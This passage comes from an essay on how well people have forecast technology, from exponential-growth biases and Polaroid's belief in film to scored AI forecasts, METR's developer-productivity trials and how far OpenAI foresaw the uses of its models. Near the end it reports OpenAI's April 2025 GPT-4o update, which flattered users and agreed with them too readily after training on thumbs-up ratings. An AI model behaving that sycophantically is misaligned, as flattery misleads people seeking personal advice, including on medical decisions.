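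Wagenaar and Timmers summarised the answers with a formula in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978). When a series grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people's estimates grow by a factor of about α × e^(βb), where α is 1 or slightly more and β is usually below 0.2. If a quantity doubles at each step, e^b is 2, so with α = 1 and β = 0.2, a person's estimate grows by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15. After five steps, the quantity is 32 times as large, but the person expects it to have only doubled.

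More recent work supports the basic finding. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people, who extended straight lines accurately but often underestimated exponential growth.

However, prices of computer equipment fall, and Timmers and Wagenaar reported in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977) that people made considerably smaller errors when a series decreased. With numbers instead of graphs, about a quarter of the participants gave answers that fitted the mathematical rule. The best-known experiments may therefore exaggerate how badly managers judge a falling price. A manager who follows the price of one machine should make smaller errors than one who follows how much computing a dollar will buy, although both are watching the same progress.

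These experiments also don't test the simpler mistake of not extending the series at all, because every participant knew the quantity was changing and had to predict how far it would go. A planner who compares a new product with the old one at this year's prices may never ask how those prices will change. Predicting the change correctly isn't enough either. DEC's Gordon Bell correctly predicted in 1972 that computers would keep getting cheaper, yet two years later the company turned down a personal computer.

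### Believing in the old source of profit

Polaroid sold its instant cameras at or below cost and earned its profits from film. According to lecture slides by Davies (2009), its sales grew by 23 percent a year from the late 1940s to the late 1970s. The slides quote a manager who said that in photography "all the money is in the software", meaning film.

*Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) examines how Polaroid responded to digital photography, a story Gavetti later retold in the Tuck School of Business' *The Business Case For An Open Mind*. Polaroid began investing in digital imaging in the early 1980s. A few years later, a research group tried to build a digital camera that printed its own pictures, but neither the camera nor the printing was good enough. The group then concentrated on the camera, and by 1993 it had a working prototype of a megapixel camera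 for consumers, arguably the first in the world.

Polaroid's senior managers did not want a product that sold no film. They prevailed, and developers had to work on a digital X-ray machine, which flopped. Polaroid declared bankruptcy in 2001. Gavetti blames what he calls cognitive inertia: managers kept their old picture of the business even though the company had the skills to do something else. If they judged each idea by how much film it would sell, they would have rejected a digital camera without asking how many people would buy it.

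The belief about profits also included a forecast about use, because film makes money only if people want prints. Gary DiCamillo, who ran Polaroid from 1995 to 2001, said in 2008 that young people no longer wanted them. The Verge Today's *As polaroid fades away technicolor tries to innovate* quotes him as calling the expectation that people would want prints "the major mistake we all made". Managers may not have thought of this expectation as a forecast, since it had been right for the company's whole history.

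The study is good evidence that a belief influenced Polaroid's decisions, but weaker evidence that the belief ruined the company. Polaroid sold digital cameras in the 1990s, and some were among the most popular. The managers' low opinion of hardware was also partly right. Digital cameras became a difficult, highly competitive business, and camera phones later took most of the market.

Kodak, like Polaroid, earned its money from film. Gavetti groups the two companies together, but in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, Vinokurova (2023) examined Kodak's internal documents and other records from the half-century before its bankruptcy and found "limited evidence of inertia". Kodak spent heavily on digital research, sold several digital products, bought promising companies, and set up separate units for digital technology from the 1980s onwards. It still went bankrupt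 in 2012. Polaroid might therefore have failed even if its managers had abandoned their belief in film.

### Clarke's failures of nerve and imagination

*Profiles of the Future* (Clarke, 1962) classifies bad predictions as failures of nerve or failures of imagination. In a failure of nerve, the expert has all the relevant facts but can't accept where they lead. The astronomer Simon Newcomb, for example, claimed to prove that flight was impossible when the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print. In a failure of imagination, the expert reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for vital ones that nobody has discovered yet. Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that people could never learn the chemical composition of the stars. Within decades, scientists were doing so with the spectroscope, which splits light into its colours.

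Some of the cases fit the distinction between failures of nerve and failures of imagination. AT&T's headquarters had access to Baran's simulations and to digital engineers who could explain them, so its belief that his network couldn't work was a failure of nerve. The Bell Labs lawyers who saw no use for the laser in telephones showed a failure of imagination, because its value in telephones depended on optical fibre that did not yet exist.

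Most misjudgements of use fit neither of Clarke's categories. Larry Roberts knew that a network could carry email, but thought it unimportant. Polaroid's managers had a working digital camera in their own building. Clarke's distinction concerns what is possible, so it works well for capability forecasts but poorly for predictions of what people will do with something that works. Clarke stretched his own definition when he called the remark about messenger boys a "failure of imagination", because the telephone already existed and nobody needed to discover anything more about it.

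The two categories also do not cover forecasts that were too high. Clarke thought that too much imagination was much rarer than too little, but the Picturephone and General Electric's expectations for time-sharing suggest that it is common enough in company plans. Clarke made such forecasts himself. In the talk in which he mentioned the messenger boys, he said that within ten years homes would have a console with a screen, camera and keyboard, on which people would choose headlines and enlarge the stories they wanted. He described the use very well but was too early by at least fifteen years. He also suggested breeding a more intelligent animal, perhaps from the chimpanzee, to end the shortage of servants. This proposal relied on one-for-one replacement, the same habit of thought he had mocked in an engineer a few pages earlier.

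### Why past errors look worse than they were

None of these habits is always harmful. In *Cognition and Capabilities*, a study of missed opportunities in the computer industry, Langlois (1994) concluded that a firm's ability to innovate depends on how well its way of thinking fits the change it faces. Polaroid's belief in film suited instant photography but not digital photography. However, historians usually judge the fit after they know what happened.

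Fischhoff measured how much that knowledge matters in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). He gave students in Israel a description, about 150 words long, of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and asked them to estimate the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Some students read only the description. Others also read a sentence saying which outcome had occurred, and for most of them that sentence was false.

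The students who were not told the outcome gave the British a 34 percent chance of victory and the Gurkhas 21 percent. Those who read that the British had won put the chance of a British victory at 57 percent, and those who read that the Gurkhas had won put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38 percent. In all 24 comparisons across the different events, an outcome seemed more likely to those told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

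Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence said that British officers had become cautious only after sharp defeats. Students who believed that the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 out of 7, while those who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. In two further experiments, Fischhoff found that people overestimated how much they would have known without being told the outcome, and how much other people had known. Fischhoff and Beyth likewise reported that people generally could not tell how far knowing the outcome had changed their judgement.

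FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the work, from 2021, and two failed attempts, from 2024 and 2025. The successful study had 890 participants and found a medium-sized effect (the groups differed by 0.60 standard deviations). Hindsight bias probably exists, but the doubling of the odds in the first experiment is not a reliable measure of its size.

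To illustrate hindsight bias, suppose that a well-informed person in 1964 would have given time-sharing a 30 percent chance of becoming more popular than batch processing, or odds of 3 to 7. If hindsight doubles those odds to 6 to 7, a historian will think the chance was about 46 percent, and IBM's managers will seem to have ignored an outcome almost as likely as not. The historian will also give MIT's complaints more weight than the wishes of the many customers who wanted faster batch processing. Hindsight bias also leads people to judge failed optimists too harshly. The Picturephone now looks doomed from the start, but Hough and colleagues, who had no videophones to sell, also expected video calls to grow.

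Participants can also misremember what they expected. Roberts, for example, may have unknowingly revised his memory of what he had expected of email. According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), people who underestimate how much they had to learn can become overconfident, and then the future surprises them more than it should.

### Errors of thought or errors of interest?

A manager who expects a new product to fail may be reasoning badly or protecting an existing business. At Polaroid these explanations are nearly impossible to separate, because the belief in film and the profits from film favoured the same decision. AT&T is a better test, because its profits alone can't explain why Bell Labs' digital engineers disagreed with its analogue engineers and with headquarters about Baran's network.

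The split doesn't rule out personal interests. An analogue engineer's skills would lose value in a digital network, while a digital engineer's would gain. Engineers who found digital ideas convincing may also have chosen to work on them. Headquarters had responsibilities that the laboratory didn't, including a telephone network full of old equipment. Above all, Baran reports that the digital engineers agreed the network could work, but not that they wanted AT&T to build it or foresaw how people would use it. Even if they had persuaded headquarters that it would work, managers might still have refused to build it to avoid creating a competitor.

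Many of Baran's colleagues at RAND also doubted his plan at first. He answered their objections with simulations, cost estimates and designs, and he recalled that by the time his reports came out in 1964, AT&T was the only major opponent left. The early doubts suggest an error of thought, because even people with nothing to lose shared them. AT&T had the most to lose and held out longest, which suggests that its interests helped to preserve its doubts. It had long denied that its network was vulnerable to attack, so agreeing with Baran would also have meant admitting that it had been wrong. But the evidence is again Baran's own account, and people at RAND knew more about computers than AT&T's managers did, so they may simply have found his answers easier to follow.

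The habit lasted for decades. Spencer (2017), in *TUHS Digest, Vol 14, Issue 63*, an online discussion of computer history, recalled working at AT&T from 1992 with many talented people who still distrusted anything that wasn't a circuit, which Spencer called "a real blind spot". Packet networks had by then been running for more than twenty years, so these engineers could hardly doubt that the technology worked. AT&T still had an enormous investment in circuits, but it also had strong reason to understand the packet networks that were starting to compete with them.

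## How accurate have forecasts of AI been?

Much of the evidence about AT&T, DEC and IBM comes from people recalling, years later, what they or their colleagues had expected. Forecasts of AI are easier to check because, since 2022, several organisations have collected them with numbers and dates and scored them once the outcomes were known. Most of these forecasts are about what AI will be able to do. Fewer are about how much people will use it or pay for it, and most forecasts of its effect on the whole economy are too recent to score.

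AI forecasters used to have a reputation for expecting too much. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared dozens of predictions of human-level AI and found that the experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts and to those in older predictions that had already failed.

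### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about world politics. The others were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive reasons. Participants stopped revising their forecasts on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

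By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Three of them concerned benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions for comparing AI models, and another concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

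| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters' 2.3 percent amounts to odds of about 42 to 1 against. The four errors have the same cause. Language models improved much faster than most people expected, and anyone who did not foresee that would have got all four questions wrong.

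The participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The machines removed 0.01 million. The forecast ratios are about 0.03 and 0.02, or −1.5 and −1.8 on the logarithmic scale. General pessimism about new technology therefore doesn't explain the low forecasts for AI.

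Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions asked about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and both rules work well on such questions. But assuming no change would have worked very badly on the AI questions.

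### Test scores and revenue in 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI's progress during 2025, and 421 did so. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes most of them as fairly junior people with some experience of AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their median forecasts compare with the outcomes as follows:

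| | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.92 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.32 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.21 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 |
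| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.90 |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.31 |

The benchmark forecasts were good, but the ratios between predicted and actual final scores make them look slightly better than they were, because models had already achieved part of each final score before the year began. On Cybench, for example, forecasters expected a gain of 27 points and models gained 47, about 1.7 times as much. OSWorld's maintainers also changed most of its tasks in July, so its scores at the beginning and end of the year are not fully comparable.

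Forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. A better figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow to 3.4 times the starting figure. The same multiple of $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of nearly $22 billion, and actual revenue would have been 1.4 times that. The old starting figure therefore explains about half of the error on the logarithmic scale, and unexpectedly fast growth explains the rest.

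Some participants also gave a range that they were 80 percent sure would contain the answer. If they judged their own uncertainty well, about 80 percent of these ranges should have contained it. On average, 81 percent did for the five benchmarks, but only 58 percent did for revenue. Participants had a long series of test scores to learn from and much less data on what customers would spend.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of use, since a few companies that run AI agents all day can pay more than millions of people who ask an occasional question. Revenue forecasts are still the best-scored forecasts of demand for AI, and even people who expected AI to change the world within a few years forecast too little revenue. The same people overestimated how much public concern would grow, and it barely rose.

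Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They put it at 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for the ability to act independently, and only 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings. For the third, many forecasters had doubted that models could give much help to people without expert knowledge. Others thought the company would be reluctant to report the danger, so the 30 percent figure was partly a forecast of OpenAI's behaviour.

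Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who came third in the survey, made much the same errors. Her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, reports that her benchmark forecasts were somewhat too high and her revenue forecast much too low. AI Digest ran another survey for 2026, but most of its questions can't be scored until the year is over.

### Faster progress in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 to collect repeated forecasts from the same people. For the second round, the institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people in the industry, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

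AI models exceeded some of the panel's forecasts within months. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14 percent of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one set of these problems.

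The panel also gave AI a 20 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2030, according to a summary by Bazir. In September 2026, about a year after the survey, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by AI agents, to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. This doesn't prove the 20 percent forecast wrong. But if the panel thought every year equally likely, its forecast implied only about a 4 percent chance of a solution in the first year.

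In April and May 2026, the panel forecast how long a software task the best AI model would be able to complete 80 percent of the time. The survey used a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which defines a task's length as the time human experts take to do it. When the survey opened, the best model could complete tasks of 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model, so more than four-fifths of the rise that experts expected by December had already happened.

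Panel members still put the largest changes a long way off. They estimated when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI here means AI that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional in the top tenth at no more than five times the cost. Experts gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Nobody can check these dates yet. An expert whose forecast for a programming test was far too low could still be right about AGI, which also requires judgement and reliability in thousands of different jobs.

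The panel's forecasts for 2040 cannot be checked yet, but its changes of mind are informative. In 2025 and 2026, its members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards rank as a 7 and electricity as an 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, which brought it closer to the experts'.

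Even forecasters who expected rapid progress had to revise their estimates upwards. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that by December the best model would complete half of all software tasks that take a person 24 hours. A model reached about 12 hours in February, and she raised her guess for December to more than 100 hours in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). The February measurement was very uncertain, plausibly anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, because METR's test set contained few tasks that long. The AI Futures Project, a group known for predicting very fast progress, also reported in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI agents had improved at coding faster than it expected.

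Cotra had also set ten practical challenges for 2026, five that she thought AI would probably meet and five that it probably wouldn't. She scored them in August, partly with the help of AI models, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Overall, she judged that AI was meeting them 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted. AI was furthest ahead in mathematics, where several systems had earned perfect scores at the 2026 olympiad. But she had found no clear case of an AI organising a child's birthday party for 20 guests, although every part of the job seemed within reach. Organising a wedding was well beyond AI. The challenges it met early were mostly those with a clear goal and no other people to deal with.

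A single test stops being useful for measuring progress once models get nearly everything right, which the research group Epoch AI finds usually takes one to three years. Its Epoch Capabilities Index therefore combines many tests into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. From September 2024, the best score rose by about 14 points a year. At that rate, the best score would have risen from 162.5 in June 2026 to about 168 in early November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release on November 9, about six points above the trend, or five months ahead of it.

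The gap is larger than the usual uncertainty in a score, which is about three points either way. Bogaart and colleagues call it just one data point, and it would take several more such results to show that progress had sped up. But the gap does show that extending the trend can also give forecasts that are too low, even though individual forecasters failed to beat that method in the 2022 tournament.

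A higher index score doesn't mean a model can do someone's job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published that same month, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that led Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Three predictions by heads of AI companies

Websites that keep score of AI leaders' predictions often concentrate on the failures. *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), from the anonymous blog Intelligibberish, dismisses such predictions as marketing. The three predictions below were chosen by criteria that ignore whether they came true, so that successes could be included too. Each came from the head of a leading AI company, had a deadline no later than the end of 2026, and concerned something outsiders could check.

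In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. This was much too early for programming as a whole. In February 2026, METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic's Claude Code made about 4 percent of the changes to projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Other AI tools wrote code too, so the full share was higher, but it was very unlikely to be near 90 percent. Within Anthropic the prediction came true, though probably late. *AI copyright shifts to live answers as Brazil halts Meta* (Linford, 2026) links to a headline of November 3, 2026, that reports the company as saying Claude wrote more than 90 percent of its new code. That was 20 months after the prediction, although Anthropic may have passed the mark earlier.

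Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, correctly predicted in June 2025 that 2026 would probably bring systems that can "figure out novel insights". By August 2026, according to Cotra, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics with computer-checked proofs. A few months earlier, Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* had judged the prediction "not yet" fulfilled.

Elon Musk, the head of xAI, predicted AGI by the end of 2026. With a few weeks left, his prediction looks wrong, at least by the expert panel's demanding definition, because the best models couldn't yet meet one small research group's standard for its staff.

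Three predictions are too few to calculate a success rate, and the public mostly hears about the boldest predictions. Still, the only clear success was a forecast purely about what AI would be able to do. Amodei's prediction also depended on how quickly millions of programmers would hand their work to AI, and it was much more accurate for his own company than for others.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

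From February to June 2025, METR ran a careful test of what people expect AI to do for their work. Becker, Rush and colleagues describe it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 experienced programmers and paid them $150 an hour. Each programmer worked on a large, well-known open-source project, and they had spent an average of five years on their projects.

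The developers listed 246 real tasks that needed doing, which took about two hours each on average. For every task, they estimated how long it would take with AI and without it. The researchers then decided at random whether to allow AI for that task. Because the developers had defined each task beforehand, they couldn't make AI look better by choosing easier work for it. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers measured the effect as:

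change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The result was +19 percent, which means that tasks took longer with AI. The researchers had also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists to predict it, after giving them details of the trial. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the estimates come to:

| | Minutes with AI | Measured time ÷ estimate |
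|---|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | 76 | 1.57 |
| Machine-learning specialists | 62 | 1.92 |
| Economists | 61 | 1.95 |
| Developers, after the trial | 80 | 1.49 |
| Measured | 119 | |

As with waiting times, a ratio above 1 means the forecaster was too optimistic. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20 percent of their time. But they predicted quite well which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their estimates and the actual times.

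Because the study had only 16 developers, the true slowdown could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. But even 2 percent would be far from the savings everyone expected. METR (2025) considered people's poor estimates a much more reliable finding than the slowdown itself. The developers knew their projects extremely well, which left AI less room to help. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions and spent time writing instructions, waiting for answers and correcting them. Some found the work less tiring with AI, which may be why it felt faster.

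METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. This time the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, and the new ones 4 percent less. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have made no difference. If the 18 percent figure is about right, the returning developers' original forecast of a 24 percent reduction was mainly wrong about when AI would become that useful.

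The second trial probably understates the benefit of AI. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without it. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing by hand. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a time saving of 12 percent on tasks where developers expected AI to save them at least an hour, compared with 5 percent on the rest. Developers could therefore partly predict where AI would help, even when they overestimated how much.

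In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median worker reported working three times as fast with AI. The workers reported a smaller increase in the value of their work, with medians of 1.4 to 2 times across different versions of the question (METR, 2026). People may use AI to quickly do things they would otherwise not have bothered to do, such as building an attractive display for their data.

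Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. Anthropic's surveys of its staff have the same weakness, because they also rely on people's estimates of how they would have done without AI.

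### Did insiders forecast better?

Knowing about AI helped people forecast its capabilities, but only a little. In the 2022 tournament, the experts assigned about two and a half times as much probability to the actual AI results as the superforecasters did. By 2026 the difference had nearly disappeared, and on some questions it had reversed. Superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no better at predicting benchmark scores than people who expected it later.

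The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in that survey. This is an impressive result, but it covers only staff who agreed to be named alongside their published forecasts.

Expertise in AI did not help people predict how AI would affect experienced programmers' work. Machine-learning specialists and economists made almost the same forecast, and both were further off than the programmers themselves, who knew the work. The programmers were still badly wrong, even after weeks of using the tools. They could not see how long a task they did with AI would have taken without it.

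Many developers in the trial kept using Cursor afterward, and by late 2025 some developers were turning down paid work rather than do it without AI. People clearly wanted these tools for reasons other than measured speed. Someone who had correctly predicted that AI would slow the developers in the trial by 19 percent might have wrongly predicted that programmers would give up on it.

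## Have AI labs foreseen how people would use their models?

Outside forecasters had little data on what AI companies' customers wanted, but the companies can see what people type. OpenAI has published the most about its expectations, starting with its fears of misuse in 2019.

### The misuse OpenAI feared

GPT-2 was a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict the next word, which lets it continue any passage a person starts. OpenAI announced it in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) but withheld the full model because it worried about "malicious applications of the technology", such as writing fake news, impersonating others, and mass-producing spam and abuse.

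OpenAI's decision not to release the full GPT-2 model at first was controversial, because AI researchers usually share their work openly. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release, and argued that judging misuse takes people from several disciplines who know the history of related fields. OpenAI released the model in stages. According to MIT Technology Review, it first published a version 8 percent of the full size and then one about a quarter of the size. OpenAI's stated reason, quoted in VentureBeat, was to use what it learned from the smaller models when deciding about the larger ones. It released the complete model in November 2019.

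OpenAI was right about GPT-2's ability. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that the company's research partners found the model's output could be as credible as *New York Times* articles. But OpenAI had found no malicious uses of the versions then available, and in November it still had no strong evidence of any. This doesn't show that the fear of malicious use was mistaken, because people ran GPT-2 on their own computers, where OpenAI couldn't watch them, and a propagandist had no reason to announce it.

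OpenAI kept the next model, GPT-3, on its own machines. From June 2020, developers could reach it only through an API, an interface that let their programs send text to the model and receive its replies. Staff could therefore see how people used it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, had listed possible misuses, including misinformation, spam, phishing and fraudulent student essays.

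Two years later, in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI reported stopping hundreds of people or groups who tried to misuse GPT-3. It had prepared mainly for misleading political content, and for malicious software written with Codex, its programming model. But many of the cases were uses it had not expected, or had not expected to be so common, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also limited the length of GPT-3's replies, because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. In a pilot study, the limit had little effect on violations, and OpenAI came to think that short posts might be the greater danger.

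OpenAI's list of possible misuses was good, but the company gave too much weight to influence operations. It is unclear by how much, because OpenAI published no count for each kind of misuse, and because influence operations try to hide, while someone acting out a racist fantasy may not. The influence operations it had feared in 2019 did happen. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert operations, none of which seemed to have gained a much larger audience by using its models.

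OpenAI's forecast about student essays was correct, but it did little good. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the middle of a school year and did not release a tool for detecting AI-written text until two months later. The tool caught 26 percent of such text in OpenAI's own test, and the company withdrew it that July.

### A research preview

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free "research preview" to collect feedback on the model's strengths and weaknesses. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel (2023) report in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* that employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days, at least ten times as many.

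The story of the bet appeared a year after the event, but interviews from three months after the launch support it. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built from the people who made it* (Heaven, 2023), four of ChatGPT's makers said its popularity had surprised them. One of them, John Schulman, had expected it to gain a following, but not to become so popular with the general public.

OpenAI's staff knew what the model behind ChatGPT could do. The company had offered closely related models to developers since January 2022, and in March it reported that developers overwhelmingly preferred versions trained to follow instructions. Those versions came out of research on the long-term problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, not out of an effort to attract customers. ChatGPT mainly added a free web page where anybody could talk with the model. Its makers had worked with such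 models for so long that they may have forgotten how surprising a newcomer would find one.

*OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025) gives OpenAI's own figures of 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. By then, OpenAI's target of a billion was slightly too high. The Information reported in late July 2026 that ChatGPT was close to a billion weekly users, seven months after the target date, which was therefore about the end of 2025. According to CTV News, OpenAI reached 900 million only in late February 2026, and American news outlets mentioned stronger competition. ChatGPT therefore had between 800 and 900 million weekly users at the target date, which gives a ratio of actual to forecast users of 0.8 to 0.9.

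The target was close to what recent growth implied. dig.watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI's value hits $500 billion* gives a figure of 500 million weekly users for the end of March 2025. Growth from 500 to 800 million in six months is about 8 percent a month, and three more months at that rate would have made the total about a billion. OpenAI's staff had no similar growth record to extrapolate from in 2022, which helps explain why the earlier error was so much larger.

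In *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on September 29, OpenAI mentioned "our collective 1.2B weekly users". On these figures, OpenAI took about five months to add 100 million users and then about two months to add another 200 million. Either growth accelerated sharply or the newer figure covers more products.

### Plugins and the GPT Store

In March 2023 OpenAI introduced plugins, which let ChatGPT use other companies' services, for example to search for flights or fill a grocery basket. Within about two months Sam Altman told a private meeting of developers that plugins, apart from web browsing, had not found a market. Raza Habib, who attended, published notes that he later took down at OpenAI's request. In his account, Altman said that many companies thought they wanted their apps inside ChatGPT but really wanted ChatGPT inside their apps. OpenAI closed plugins in April 2024.

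By then OpenAI had opened the GPT Store, a catalogue of custom versions of ChatGPT that people could make by writing instructions and uploading files. In January 2024 it announced that users had created more than three million of them, and promised to pay the builders of popular ones. That number shows that many people wanted to make a custom version, but it doesn't measure how many wanted to use someone else's. OpenAI tested payments with a small group but did not start a general programme that year.

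OpenAI had expected a public shop for custom versions of ChatGPT, but they did better inside companies, where they were used more like office templates. In a December 2025 report, OpenAI estimated that about a fifth of its business customers' messages went through a custom version or a project, which is a workspace with its own files and instructions.

OpenAI didn't abandon the original idea. It announced apps inside ChatGPT in October 2025 and plugins again in September 2026. It has not published figures showing whether the idea was wrong in 2023 or just early. Either way, OpenAI overestimated demand for plugins and the GPT Store within months of badly underestimating demand for ChatGPT.

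### Personal advice and GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault called sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI explained the mistake on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. It had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the part of the training that had limited flattery. The usual tests gave good results, and a small group of users seemed to like the new version in a trial. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the favourable results. It added that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, "something we didn't see as much even a year ago".

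Researchers had known about sycophancy for years. It became more serious when people used models for personal advice, because flattery does more harm to someone deciding whether to stop taking a medicine than to someone choosing a slide title.

Companionship was easier to foresee than most uses. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple conversation program, on MIT's time-sharing system, and was disturbed to find people confiding in it. Companion apps such as Replika had millions of users before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI's staff may have known all this and still thought of their product as a tool for work and study.

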